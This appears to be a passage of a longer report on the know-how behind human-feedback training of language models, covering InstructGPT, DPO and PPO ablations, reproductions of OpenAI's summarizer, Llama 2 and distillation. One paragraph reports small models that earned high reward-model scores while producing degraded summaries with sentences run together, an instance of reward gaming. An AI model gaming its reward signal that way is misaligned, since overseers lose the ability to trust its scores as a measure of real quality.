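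To collect these prompts, OpenAI needed a product that already worked to some extent. It first trained a supervised model on the labelers' prompts and released it in beta in early 2021. Customers then began giving the model the kind of instructions the researchers needed.

The reward model overfit because of how rankings were split into pairs. Each answer in a ranking of nine appears in eight pairs, so when all the pairs were shuffled together, the model could learn from the same answer eight separate times. Training on a prompt's pairs together also reduced computation, because the model had to process each answer only once. The instability of the largest reward model mattered for PPO too, because the researchers used the reward model as the starting point for PPO's value function.

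Human-feedback training added little computing to what GPT-3 had already required, and most of the addition was for reinforcement learning. Training the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, each equal to a day of computing at a million billion operations per second. Supervised fine-tuning took another 4.9 and reinforcement learning 60.

These figures cover only the final training runs. Ouyang and colleagues say that data collection and experimental runs also cost a fraction of what GPT-3 did, but they give no figure for wages or researchers' time. Know-how can be scarce even when using it takes little computing power, so the low figures mainly show that a firm with a strong base model could afford to try. A firm without one would first have to train it, which would take more than fifty times as much computing power as InstructGPT's recipe.

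### Which steps improved the answers

Ouyang and colleagues compared four ways of using GPT-3. The plain model did worst. Giving it a well-chosen set of examples before each request improved its answers considerably, supervised fine-tuning improved them further, and the models trained with PPO did best.

Labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to plain GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, and to GPT-3 prompted with examples 71% of the time. Finding those examples took very little work. Two researchers each spent an hour writing the best opening text they could, then chose the winner by the reward model's scores. The comparison with plain GPT-3 therefore exaggerates what human-feedback training added for customers who knew how to write a good prompt, though it is more informative about those who simply typed a request.

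InstructGPT also beat the supervised model 73% of the time. Both models started from the same GPT-3, so this is some evidence that the later stages of human-feedback training helped. But the supervised model was trained only on the demonstrations, while InstructGPT was also trained on rankings for about 33,000 prompts. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the reinforcement-learning algorithm and how much from the additional human judgments, or what the same labelers could have achieved by writing more demonstrations.

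The test might also have favored InstructGPT because customers had written the prompts for earlier InstructGPT models. The researchers repeated the test with prompts customers had written for GPT-3 and got similar results, although InstructGPT's lead shrank a little for the larger models. They also took the test prompts from customers whose prompts they had not used in training.

### What customers' prompts were worth

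FLAN and T0 are public collections of language tasks, such as classifying a review or answering a question about a passage, each with a written instruction. Ouyang and colleagues tuned the largest GPT-3 on about a million examples from each collection. Labelers preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN-tuned model 78% of the time and to the T0-tuned model 79% of the time.

Their explanation is that the public collections did not resemble what customers wanted. Researchers had favored tasks that a computer could mark automatically, especially classification and question answering. Those two made up about 18% of customers' use, while writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. The public tasks were also less varied than real requests. A firm that had used the standard tests to decide what to train for would have put most of its effort into a small part of the market.

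InstructGPT differed from the FLAN and T0 models in its training method as well as its data, so those results can't all be due to the prompts. OpenAI's supervised model is a fairer comparison because it also learned only by imitation. It was trained on about 13,000 examples instead of a million, yet the FLAN model beat it only 30% of the time and the T0 model did so only 27% of the time, so having suitable examples mattered more than having many.

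But labelers had written almost nine tenths of the prompts used to train the supervised model. Customers influenced some of these indirectly, because OpenAI asked labelers to write prompts for the uses that applicants for access had described. Even so, a good part of the advantage over public data came from work that another firm could have commissioned. Ouyang and colleagues did not train a version of InstructGPT on labelers' prompts alone, so they did not measure how much the customers' own prompts added.

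Customers' prompts were probably most valuable as information about what to build. They showed OpenAI which requests were common and how people phrased them, and they provided a realistic test of whether a new model was better. But the prompts were not a representative sample, because OpenAI employees had seeded the early waiting list for the API. A firm selling to doctors or schoolchildren would have needed different prompts.

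### How much became public

The InstructGPT paper gave rivals much more than the basic idea. Besides the formulas and the engineering fixes, it includes many training settings, the size of each dataset, the criteria for choosing labelers and the instructions they received. It also includes some market information, in a table showing the share of prompts for each kind of use. A competent team could have saved months by reading it, though nobody has measured the saving.

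OpenAI released less working material as the research came closer to a product. Its 2019 code worked only with data researchers collected in advance, and left out the more complicated system behind the main summarization results. In 2020, OpenAI released the summary comparisons and code for running the finished smaller models. With InstructGPT, it released samples of the models' answers to public tests. The InstructGPT paper illustrates customers' requests with invented prompts based on real ones.

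Much of the experience stayed with the people who had done the work. Six of the 2019 paper's eight authors also worked on the 2020 summarizer, and four of the 2020 paper's authors went on to InstructGPT. At least six names appear in the labeler acknowledgments of both the 2020 and 2022 papers. This continuity fits Collins's finding that skill moves with the people who have used it, although a company might keep the same staff on related projects anyway. Rivals could also hire some of this skill, since OpenAI had found its labelers through Upwork and outside vendors.

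## Experiments that change one component at a time

OpenAI changed several things at once between its early systems, so its papers can't show which change mattered most. Researchers can separate the effects by changing one component and holding the rest fixed. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) does this for the preference data, the algorithm, the reward model, and the prompts used during reinforcement learning.

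### Four components, one starting model

The main experiments started from Tülu 2 13B, a 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 that had gone through supervised fine-tuning. The researchers scored every resulting model on 11 public tests in six categories: factual knowledge, reasoning, coding, truthfulness, safety and instruction following. The starting model averaged 56.8, with each category weighted equally.

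| Component changed | Comparison | Average scores |
|---|---|---|
| Preference data, with DPO | Worst and best of 14 datasets | 51.5 and 61.0 |
| Algorithm | DPO and PPO on the best dataset | 61.0 and 62.2 |
| Reward model, with PPO | 13 billion and 70 billion parameters | 62.2 and 62.8 |
| Prompts, with PPO and the larger reward model | Original prompts and a mix with more math and code | 62.8 and 62.4 |

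Ivison and colleagues conclude that data matters most, followed by the algorithm, the reward model and the prompts. That order is plausible, but the table exaggerates how much more data matters than the rest. They tried 14 datasets (counting two versions of one collection) but only two algorithms, and the gap between the best and worst of 14 options will usually be larger than the gap between two options.

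The lowest scores came from training on two sets of votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models. Training on the 2024 votes cut the safety score from 91.8 to 58.1. That drop alone lowered the six-category average by 5.6 points, slightly more than the average's total fall from 56.8 to 51.5. Visitors apparently tended to prefer more toxic answers. But the same votes raised the instruction-following score from 44.2 to 50.7, so a company that wanted people to like its chatbot might have found them valuable if it had another way to keep the model safe. Without the two Arena datasets, the averages ranged from 56.2 to 61.0.

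Dataset size explained little of the difference in results. HelpSteer, with 9,270 examples, led to an average of 58.0, while HH-RLHF, with 158,530 comparisons from Anthropic, led to 58.1. Half a million comparisons built from votes on web forums led to only 56.9.

HelpSteer may have done well for its size because people scored separate qualities of each answer, such as helpfulness, and the researchers averaged those scores. UltraFeedback, the best dataset, allowed a closer test because it has both an overall score and separate scores for the same answers. Picking the preferred answer by its overall score gave an average of 60.3, and picking it by the separate scores gave 61.0. A developer could adopt this labeling design just by reading about it.

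### Labels from machines

UltraFeedback collected answers from 17 language models and had GPT-4, rather than people, score them. If an outsider can get better labels by sending text to GPT-4, OpenAI and Scale AI have less of a lead from their experience managing human labelers.

However, the datasets also differ in their prompts and answers, so their ranking doesn't cleanly compare human labels with GPT-4's. The closest match came from AlpacaFarm, a research project that released one set of human preferences and one of GPT-4's. The human set led to an average score of 56.2 and the GPT-4 set to 56.9, but the GPT-4 set was twice as large. HelpSteer's human labels did better than three of the machine-made datasets, including AlpacaFarm's. Good dataset design therefore seems to matter at least as much as whether the labeler is a person.

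The scoring also favored UltraFeedback. GPT-4 judged two of the three instruction-following tests, and a model trained on GPT-4's preferences should score well when GPT-4 is the judge. When Ivison and colleagues trained one model for three passes through the data instead of one, its results kept improving on AlpacaEval 2, a test in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers with a reference model's. Its grade-school math scores peaked after the first pass and then fell. This bias can't explain the whole result, because about half of UltraFeedback's 4.2-point gain over the starting model came from the truthfulness test, which separate classifiers scored.

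In another experiment, the researchers divided UltraFeedback by the strength of the models that wrote the answers, and trained on 10,000 examples from each group. The average scores were 57.3 for strong models, 58.1 for middling ones and 57.5 for weak ones. They took this as a sign that GPT-4's choices between answers mattered more than the quality of the answers.

Those choices depended on earlier human work. OpenAI had tuned GPT-4 with human feedback, so its scores reflect some of what labelers and researchers had taught it. Training another model on those scores is a form of distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs or judgments. It lets other developers buy part of the first developer's know-how. Machine labels therefore weaken the claim that every new developer must learn to manage labelers, but they don't show that the first developer could have done without that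 skill.

Anthropic had used a model as a labeler before UltraFeedback. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), a model criticized and rewrote its own answers according to a short list of written principles, and a model then chose between pairs of answers using principles of the same kind. These choices replaced human labels for harmlessness, but people still supplied the comparisons for helpfulness. The method reduced the need to supervise human labelers, though researchers still had to write principles that a model would apply sensibly.

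By 2025 researchers could do much of this work with models that anyone can download. *When Data Is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) used a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to grade the quality and difficulty of prompts, and a small public reward model to check which answer in each pair was better. In four of the five public datasets it examined, the reward model's choice matched the original one only 70% to 80% of the time.

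Some researchers read disagreements between a dataset's original labels and a model's labels as a sign that the originals are faulty. *Elephant in the Room* (Liu, Yi and colleagues, 2024) reached a similar conclusion about HH-RLHF after relabeling it with GPT-4, and also found pairs with identical or empty answers, which are clear errors. But InstructGPT's screened contractors often disagreed with one another too, so some of what looks like bad labeling may be ordinary disagreement between reasonable judges. A model's opinion can't settle which label was right.

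### What makes preference data useful

A preference dataset might help because its preferred answers are good or because the difference between its preferred and rejected answers is clear. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) tried to separate these explanations in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*. They started from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, collected five answers to each prompt and used a reward model to rank them. Before DPO, the model's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 12.7%.

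In experiments with UltraFeedback prompts, changing the preferred answer from the second worst to the best raised the win rate from 25.8% to 36.5% when the rejected answer was always the worst. When the preferred answer was always the best, changing the rejected answer from the worst to the second best lowered the win rate only from 36.5% to 33.6%. In a further test, widening the quality gap while keeping the preferred answers identical added 0.8 to 1.4 points, while improving the preferred answers and keeping the gap similar added 7.1 to 8.7 points.

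Pan and colleagues also derived a formula for the model that DPO would produce if training worked perfectly and the preferred and rejected answers were independent draws:

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

Here $\pi_w(y\mid x)$ is the share of answer $y$ among the preferred answers to prompt $x$, $\pi_l(y\mid x)$ is its share among the rejected answers, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before DPO. The symbol $\propto$ means "is proportional to".

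Suppose a model gives answers A and B equally often, and the rejected answers contain the same even mix. A makes up 80% of the preferred answers and B the other 20%. With $\beta=1$, the ratio is 1.6 for A and 0.4 for B. Multiplying each by the original 50% gives 80% and 20%, so the tuned model reproduces the mix of preferred answers. Developers usually set $\beta$ well below 1, which would make the model favour A even more. But if both A and B are poor answers, the data contain no information about a better one.

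This suggests that a developer with excellent answers could just train a model to imitate them. Pan and colleagues tested this by comparing supervised fine-tuning on the best answers, which had a win rate of 35.8%, with a version of DPO, which had a win rate of 37.6%. The DPO version used the same answers as the preferred ones and answers from the model being trained as the rejected ones. Supervised fine-tuning still relied on preference information, because a reward model had selected the best answers.

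These results seem to conflict with the finding that answers from weak models made nearly as good training data as answers from strong ones. This may partly be because Ivison and colleagues sorted answers by the model that wrote them, so a weak model's best answers still counted as weak, while Pan and colleagues sorted answers individually. Pan and colleagues also relied mainly on AlpacaEval 2, where the quality of the preferred answers mattered more than on their other tests.

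Good answers may matter more for some algorithms than others. DPO makes the preferred answer more likely even when both answers in a pair are bad. A reward model can learn which of the two is less bad, and the language model is then trained on answers it generates itself. *Filtered Direct Preference Optimization* (Morimura, Sakamoto and colleagues, 2024) found that text quality affected DPO more than it affected training with a reward model, but its main comparison used a model with only 160 million parameters. The 13-billion-parameter experiments show no such pattern, since PPO beat DPO by 1.2 points on both the best and the worst dataset on which the researchers tried both algorithms. However, benchmark averages are an imperfect guide to how well a dataset's answers are written.

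Choosing among existing examples can also help. Djuhera and colleagues used DPO to train models on five public datasets with the same training settings, and tested them on 14 benchmarks. They then built a dataset, UltraMix, from parts of all five. Their first attempt kept well-written prompts and pairs on which the reward model agreed with the original choice. A Llama model trained on it averaged 54.16, barely above the 53.96 from TuluDPO, the best existing dataset.

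Strict filtering had removed too many ordinary requests for information and reasoning problems. The researchers put back 17,000 math and coding examples, which raised the average to 55.36. Adding another 3,000 examples of information requests and reasoning, less than 2% of the final dataset, raised it to 56.04. UltraMix was still 30% smaller than TuluDPO, and it beat TuluDPO by 1.1 to 2.5 points on all eight models they tried.

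UltraMix is a good example of know-how adding value to inputs that were already free. The exact gain is uncertain because the researchers revised the mixture after seeing its results on the same benchmarks, so it may suit those tests better than it suits real users. They also released the dataset, so other developers can use it without learning how to make one. A company with a similar private dataset would keep the advantage, but experiments on public data can't show how good the leading companies' private datasets are.

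### PPO, DPO and GRPO

PPO beat DPO on all five datasets in the direct comparison, by an average of 0.7 points. Ivison and colleagues report that the difference was statistically significant. PPO was better at coding by 2.9 points and at reasoning by 1.3, but worse at truthfulness by 2.5. It also appeared safer by 2.3 points, but that gain came entirely from the dataset of 2023 Chatbot Arena votes, which damaged safety less under PPO than under DPO. On the other four datasets, PPO was slightly less safe on average.

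The small improvement required much more training time. PPO took three days with the 13-billion-parameter reward model, plus about ten hours to train that model, while DPO took nine hours. Another team had already published the DPO settings that the researchers found worked best, so in this case the published method included most of what a newcomer needed.

PPO required more diagnosis. Writing answers took up more than 95% of its training time, so the researchers tried to speed it up by having the model answer 512 prompts at once instead of 64, but this made training severely unstable. The model had changed by the time it learned from the later answers in a batch, so calculations from the older version no longer fitted. The researchers traced the problem to the value function and fixed it by redoing the calculations with the current model before each update. Training then took 12 hours instead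 of 60, but the average score fell from 61.7 to 61.1.

That loss of 0.6 points is almost as large as PPO's average lead over DPO. A team could therefore choose the better algorithm and lose most of the benefit through one reasonable engineering decision. However, the same unmodified setup scored 61.7 in this test and 62.2 in the main experiments, so differences of about half a point deserve little weight.

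Other teams had no standard version of PPO to copy. Ivison and colleagues compared their code with four other open-source implementations on eight details, such as whether to rescale the rewards and how to initialize the value function. No two of the five made the same set of choices. A team using PPO therefore has many decisions to make, though the comparison doesn't show which differences mattered.

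A newer algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), drops the value function. The model generates several answers to the same prompt, and each answer's reward is compared with the others'. *Does RLHF Scale?* (Hou, Du and colleagues, 2024) compared GRPO with PPO on a 9-billion-parameter model, using two sizes of reward model and either 4 or 16 answers per prompt. In all four comparisons, the average scores differed by 0.3 points or less. But GRPO was less stable at first, and these scores come from a version that experienced researchers had stabilized by shrinking the negative rewards.

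Hou and colleagues also trained models with up to 200 billion parameters. With a 32-billion-parameter reward model, human-feedback training raised scores on three reasoning tests by an average of 4.4% for the 9-billion-parameter model but only 1.9% for the largest. They suspect that inaccurate reward models hold back larger systems. If so, a leading developer would have gained less from the standard recipe than small experiments suggest, unless it also had better reward models. Their result applies to learned reward models in 2024, and developers have since relied more on problems with checkable answers to train reasoning. They compared PPO with GRPO only on the smallest model, so the near tie may not hold at larger sizes.

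All these algorithms are public, so comparing them shows what a developer gains by choosing one published method over another, but it shows little about what a firm would lose if it had never heard of human-feedback training. The same experienced team also ran both sides of each comparison, which kept know-how roughly constant. The small differences between algorithms therefore don't mean that a novice team would have got similar results from them.

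### Reward models and prompts

Reward models can improve on their own tests without much improving the language models trained with them. When Ivison and colleagues trained their 13-billion-parameter reward model on about four times as much data, its score on RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model prefers the better of two answers, rose from 61.0 to 79.8. But the language model trained with it had a slightly lower average score, 61.6 instead of 62.2.

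Using the 70-billion-parameter reward model to pick the best of 16 answers improved the starting model's score by 10.3 points, compared with 5.8 for the smaller reward model. After PPO, however, the larger reward model raised the average only from 62.2 to 62.8. Most of that improvement was in grade-school math, where accuracy rose from 53% to 58%. Hou and colleagues similarly found that a larger reward model helped with reasoning, but a smaller one did better on a test of general chat.

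Liu and colleagues found that reward models made more of a difference. They ran PPO with four reward models of about 7 billion parameters, whose accuracy on a cleaned version of HH-RLHF ranged from 46% to 78%. More accurate reward models mostly produced better results, though the most accurate one came second on requests for help. The reward models' RewardBench scores covered a range similar to the one in the 13-billion-parameter experiments, so the spread in quality doesn't explain the disagreement. It is probably due more to how success was measured, since Liu and colleagues judged the trained models by a reward score instead of by their performance on a range of tasks.

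A developer can also improve a reward model by changing the mix of its data. Hou and colleagues trained reward models for math on different numbers of questions and of solutions to each question. For a dataset of a given size, having more questions with fewer solutions to each worked better than the reverse. This favors a company whose users keep sending varied requests, although a developer could also buy or write varied questions.

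Prompts for reinforcement learning were most useful when they matched the test. Training on math questions from the same source as the grade-school math test, with a 70-billion-parameter reward model, raised accuracy from the starting model's 46% to 62%. Adding math and coding prompts to a general collection didn't improve the overall average. Customers' prompts would therefore be worth more to a developer with a particular use in mind than to one that already had a broad collection.

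The added prompts lowered the average by 0.4 points on Llama 2. When the researchers repeated the recipe on the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, the prompts lowered the average much more, from 65.8 to 58.9. The researchers do not explain the difference. A developer who had copied the recipe from one model to the other would have had to notice the failure and find its cause.

### The base model and supervised fine-tuning

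Changing the base model made as much difference as most of the changes to human-feedback training. Llama 3 8B scored 61.3 after supervised fine-tuning alone, slightly more than the larger Llama 2 model scored after DPO on the best dataset. With PPO and the 70-billion-parameter reward model, Llama 3 reached 65.8, compared with 62.8 for Llama 2.

In the 2025 dataset comparison, too, better preference data did not quite make up for a weaker starting model. Djuhera and colleagues used the same examples for supervised fine-tuning of a Llama model and one of Alibaba's Qwen models. Qwen scored 56.55 before any preference training, while Llama scored 56.04 after preference training on UltraMix.

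Supervised fine-tuning also raised test scores more than the later stages did. Across the five of six categories for which Ivison and colleagues give results for the original Llama 2, its average score was 37.0. The average rose to 59.3 after supervised fine-tuning and to 64.2 after their best PPO recipe. Safety accounts for more than half of the first increase. The order of training affects these figures too, because preference training could only add improvements that supervised fine-tuning had not already made.

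Test averages may understate what customers would notice. The best PPO recipe raised the average across all six categories by 6 points over supervised fine-tuning, but it raised the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 5.0% to 26.7%. GPT-4 was both labeler and judge, which inflates the win-rate increase somewhat, but InstructGPT's human labelers also strongly preferred the PPO model to the supervised one. The 11 tests heavily weight factual knowledge, math and code, whereas more than half of the requests from OpenAI's early customers were for writing and brainstorming. A method that adds one point to the average could therefore matter a great deal to buyers or hardly at all, depending on which answers it improves.

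## Attempts to rebuild the method or copy its results

If the published method carried most of the commercial value of human-feedback training, competent outsiders should have matched OpenAI's results soon after reading its papers. If they couldn't, the papers probably left out something important. But outsiders may also have been late for reasons unrelated to know-how, such as having no money for labelers or not yet having decided to compete.

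### Rebuilding the 2020 summarizer

In March 2024, Huang and colleagues published what they called the first open reproduction of the scaling results in OpenAI's 2020 summarization paper, which showed that larger models trained with human feedback wrote better summaries. The team chose this older system because outsiders had struggled to reproduce InstructGPT. Small details can destabilize reinforcement learning, answers to general requests are hard to grade, and each training run takes a long time. Summaries are short and their faults are easier to spot, so the team could test changes quickly.

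The team trained models with 1 billion, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters from Pythia, a public family of base models, and repeated the training from four random starting points. GPT-3.5 preferred the best 6.9-billion-parameter model's summaries to human-written ones nearly 80% of the time. The two larger sizes also beat a 1.3-billion-parameter model that OpenAI had released. GPT-3.5 may favor long summaries, and human-feedback training made the summaries longer. But when summaries of similar length were compared, the models trained on human feedback still beat those that had only imitated examples.

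Two runs with the smallest model earned high scores from the reward model, but GPT-3.5 preferred their summaries to the human ones less than 20% of the time. The researchers found that these models had started running whole sentences together without spaces. This happened even though the researchers had read OpenAI's warning about optimizing too far against the reward model.

The paper lists more than 20 implementation details. One is to use separate tokens for the end of a text and for the padding after it, so that the model learns to stop. Stopping also matters during reinforcement learning, because the reward model's score is valid only at the end-of-text token. Huang and colleagues gave summaries without that token a fixed score of −1, which also taught the model to finish within the space allowed.

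Another detail is turning off dropout, which disables a random part of a network at each training step to reduce overfitting. PPO uses the ratio of each token's probabilities before and after an update. Before the first update the model hasn't changed, so the ratio should be exactly 1. With dropout, however, the two calculations use different parts of the network, so a token might get a probability of 0.30 in one and 0.36 in the other, a ratio of 1.2 by chance alone. Under the team's settings, PPO limits the incentive to move a ratio more than 20% from 1, so this noise could reach that limit before the model had learned anything. Dropout also makes the KL penalty unreliable, because the penalty depends on the same probabilities.

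Released code can settle a question that a paper leaves open, such as how to set the random starting weights of the reward model's final layer. OpenAI's paper gives their distribution as $N(0,\,1/(d+1))$, where $d$ is the number of inputs to the layer. OpenAI's code uses a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{d+1}$. Huang and colleagues call the paper's formula a minor typo and follow the code.

If $d$ is 4,096, the code's standard deviation is about 1/64. A reader who took the second term in the paper's formula as the standard deviation would use 1/4,097, making the starting weights about 64 times smaller. The formula may be correct, because many mathematicians put the variance (the square of the standard deviation) in that position, and $1/(d+1)$ is the right variance. Huang and colleagues don't report how much harm the smaller weights would do. Someone with only the paper could reasonably have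 chosen either version, and would have needed the code to check.

OpenAI's released data saved the team even more work. The team trained on 116,722 Reddit posts with human summaries and 92,858 of OpenAI's comparisons, without having to recruit or instruct labelers. The reproduction therefore tested whether outsiders could run the training, but not whether they could do the labeling, which had taken up much of OpenAI's effort.

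The team still had to guess at some steps. OpenAI's paper reports a million training episodes, more than eight times the number of posts, so the researchers assumed that OpenAI had reshuffled and reused the posts. They also noticed that summaries from OpenAI's released model always stopped within 48 tokens, and they used OpenAI's code to work out how the model had probably learned to do this. Collins's laser builders also learned from working lasers, but they could talk to the people who had built them. Huang and colleagues mention no help from OpenAI's staff, which suggests that code, data and a working model can replace some of that personal contact.

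They were not typical readers, though, because Huang had already co-written a guide to 37 implementation details of PPO and a study of the details of OpenAI's 2019 system. This fits Cohen and Levinthal's argument that prior experience helps people absorb outside knowledge.

The gap of about three and a half years between the papers doesn't mean that the work took that long. Huang and colleagues don't say when they started, and the Pythia models they used appeared only in 2023. Many outsiders also had little reason to rebuild a PPO system. According to Hou and colleagues, simpler methods such as DPO had become widely popular among open-source developers. Companies that had got PPO working privately didn't have to publish a reproduction.

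### When well-funded rivals caught up

Companies with more money produced human-feedback systems well before the open reproduction appeared.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 2022 | OpenAI makes InstructGPT the default on its API |
| April 2022 | Anthropic publishes a paper on its own assistant |
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| By May 2023 | Google has released Bard, and Anthropic has released Claude |
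| July 2023 | Meta releases Llama 2-Chat |
| March 2024 | Huang and colleagues publish their reproduction |

Anthropic described its assistant in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) less than three months after OpenAI announced InstructGPT, too soon to have started by reading about it. Dario Amodei, one of Anthropic's founders, was an author of the 2017, 2019 and 2020 papers on human feedback. Anthropic's speed is therefore better evidence that people take their skills to new companies than that outsiders could learn the method from papers.

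Anthropic built a working assistant without copying OpenAI's way of choosing labelers. Roughly 20 crowdworkers supplied about 80% of Anthropic's data. Its researchers judged these workers mainly by how sophisticated and varied their conversations with the model were, on the theory that people who wrote well would also judge answers well. OpenAI had relied partly on labelers' agreement with its own researchers. Its assistant also worked, so neither screening rule was essential, although both companies had researchers who knew enough to invent a rule and check the results.

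Anthropic had trained an assistant with human feedback by April 2022 but did not release its public chatbot, Claude, until 2023. Learning the basic method therefore can't explain the whole delay. Improving the model, building a product and deciding whether to release it could each have taken some of that time.

Google's Bard is harder to interpret. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, May 2023) lists it among the chatbots already released, so it followed ChatGPT by six months at most. But Google had its own large language models before then, and Bard's release date doesn't show how much of the work began after ChatGPT's success.

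Meta trained the Llama 2 models between January and July 2023, according to *Model Details*, its factsheet for them. Llama 2-Chat appeared about 18 months after OpenAI announced InstructGPT, but Meta had been training for only about the last six of those months. Meta may have prepared data or studied the method earlier, but it still needed far less than 18 months to make the system work once it had decided to build it.

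### What Meta bought and what it had to learn

Meta used far more preference data than any earlier developer had described. Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Llama 2*, report 1,418,091 comparisons collected for the project, about eight times as many as in Anthropic's public dataset. The typical example was a conversation with several turns. Meta also added about 1.5 million comparisons from public sources.

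Lambert's newsletter review of the release, Interconnects' *Llama 2* (2023), gives two inconsistent estimates of what the preference data cost. One is about $25 million, and the other, which he had corrected, is more than $8 million. These work out to roughly $18 and $6 per comparison. Neither estimate comes from Meta, but even the lower one is more than most university groups could have afforded.

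Buying good training data took some skill. Meta started supervised fine-tuning with public examples, then found that many third-party datasets were too narrow or too poor for a chatbot. Its results improved notably when it set aside millions of those examples and used 27,540 new ones from its vendors. Data from different vendors also produced markedly different models, so Meta had to check what it bought.

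The researchers compared 180 human-written answers with the model's own and found that the model's were often just as good. They then moved labelers from writing answers to comparing them. A firm following InstructGPT's original mix of data would not have made this change.

Each round of training changed how Meta's chatbot answered, so Meta also needed new comparisons. It collected them in weekly batches, using answers from recent versions of the chatbot. OpenAI had found continuous collection hard to manage in 2019 and switched to large batches. Meta's weekly schedule was a compromise between keeping the data current and leaving time to check it.

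Meta trained five successive versions of a model with human feedback. The third was worse at writing rhymes than earlier ones. The researchers suspected that it had forgotten older skills because it had learned only from the second version's answers. They added the best answers from all earlier versions to the training data and reported a considerable improvement, but gave no figures. Meta also found that its setup for training the largest model made generating answers about 20 times slower, and fixed this by gathering the model's parameters onto each machine before generating.

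Meta trained its first four versions with rejection sampling and without PPO. In rejection sampling, the model writes several answers to a prompt, and developers train it to imitate the one the reward model scores highest. Meta then added PPO, which in Lambert's reading gave a small further improvement. A rival could therefore get most of the way to a competitive chatbot without mastering PPO, which had caused other teams so much trouble.

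Llama 2-Chat came close to ChatGPT on the requests Meta tested. In a comparison on about 4,000 prompts, people preferred the largest Llama 2-Chat model 36% of the time and rated the two models equal 31.5% of the time, which leaves ChatGPT ahead in about 32.5% of cases. However, Meta ran the test itself and included no prompts about coding or reasoning. On a standard coding test, the Llama 2 base model scored 29.9, compared with 48.1 for GPT-3.5. OpenAI had also released the stronger GPT-4 before Llama 2 came out.

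Llama 2 is good evidence that a rich company could reproduce most of what human-feedback training had added to ChatGPT. Meta had a base model close to GPT-3.5 on general knowledge and school math, many skilled staff, and enough money to buy a very large amount of data. Its results don't show which of these was necessary. But if OpenAI's unwritten know-how had been the main barrier, Meta would probably have needed much longer or ended up with a clearly worse chatbot.

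The know-how probably required a team. In Interconnects, Lambert guesses that one to three people could release a good instruction-following model, but that human-feedback training like Meta's needs at least six to ten, partly because someone has to manage the vendors. Many small groups could not assemble a team that size, but it would be a minor expense for Meta.

Meta then made the work easier for others by publishing its methods in detail and letting most companies use the finished models commercially, with an exception for products with 700 million or more monthly users. It did not release its preference comparisons or reward models. Another developer could use Llama 2-Chat without reproducing the training, but would need its own preference data to train a different model in the same way.

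### Copying answers instead of rebuilding the method

A cheaper approach is distillation, in which a developer trains a model to imitate a finished chatbot's answers without hiring the original labelers or knowing the full training method.

In 2023, several groups tried to imitate the leading companies' models. Researchers at Stanford trained Alpaca, a version of Meta's first LLaMA model, on answers from an OpenAI model. Another group then built an imitation model called Vicuna and claimed that it reached 90% of the quality of ChatGPT and Bard. Some people in the industry concluded that the leading companies would soon lose their advantage.

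Gudibande and colleagues tested this claim by building imitation models. They gathered about 50,000 conversations that users had posted on ShareGPT, plus tens of thousands of ChatGPT's answers from other public sources. They did not have to pay OpenAI for any of this data. They trained GPT-2 and LLaMA models with up to 13 billion parameters on different amounts of it.

About 70 crowdworkers compared the imitation models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which was which. They judged around 70% of the best imitation model's answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. But on tests of factual knowledge, coding and problem solving, imitation produced little or no improvement and sometimes made the model worse.

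| 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model | Accuracy on factual questions |
|---|---:|
| Before imitation | 20% |
| After imitating general conversations | 15% |
| After imitating answers to similar factual questions | 27% |
| ChatGPT, for comparison | 31% |

The models copied ChatGPT's style much better than its knowledge. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the original LLaMA did the same 13% of the time, while the model trained on the most imitation data did so 81% of the time. ChatGPT itself, when asked again, gave a list only 83% of the time. The imitations also sounded as confident as ChatGPT, so crowdworkers without specialist knowledge could easily miss their mistakes.

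Gudibande and colleagues call imitation a false promise, and it did fail to give small developers a model as capable as ChatGPT. But most of ChatGPT's factual knowledge came from its base model, so the failure to copy that knowledge is weak evidence of how hard the tuning was to copy. The imitations did learn to follow instructions, organize answers and refuse unsuitable requests, which is largely what OpenAI had paid labelers to teach. The researchers concluded that a company with an equally good base model could easily copy another's persona and behavior without paying for its own fine-tuning data.

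A company that relied on private tuning data and a base model anyone could obtain was therefore easier to copy than one with a better base model. This suggests that a lasting advantage was more likely to come from factors outside RLHF.

Imitation was not a full substitute, however. In Meta's human tests, the 34-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat had a win rate of more than 75% against a Vicuna model of nearly the same size. Llama 2's better base model explains some of the gap, but Meta's large investment in human preference comparisons probably helped too. Gudibande and colleagues had also tested only a simple kind of copying. They did not use ChatGPT to judge answers, as UltraFeedback's developers later did with GPT-4.

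### DeepSeek-R1 and its reproductions

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. R1 shows how quickly outsiders could use a newer recipe for post-training, the training done after the base model is built. It is an imperfect comparison with ChatGPT because its training relied heavily on problems with checkable answers, which don't require labelers to compare answers or a reward model to predict the labelers' choices.

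DeepSeek released the models and explained the main steps, including GRPO and rewards based on fixed rules. It withheld the training data and many of the settings (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1*, 2025).

Many attempts began with distillation. DeepSeek had already used about 800,000 examples, apparently generated largely with R1, to train smaller models built on other companies' base models. Outsiders couldn't get those examples, but they could ask R1 to solve new problems and keep the solutions. Within about 100 days, several groups had published such datasets, and some had matched DeepSeek's smaller models on mathematics tests. The following models all started from 32-billion-parameter versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5.

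| Developer or project | Training examples | AIME 2024 | MATH500 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| DeepSeek | 800,000 | 72.6% | 94.3% |
| AM | 1.4 million | 72.7% | 96.2% |
| Light-R1 | About 79,000 | 73.0% | Not reported |
| LIMO | 817 | 57.1% | 94.8% |

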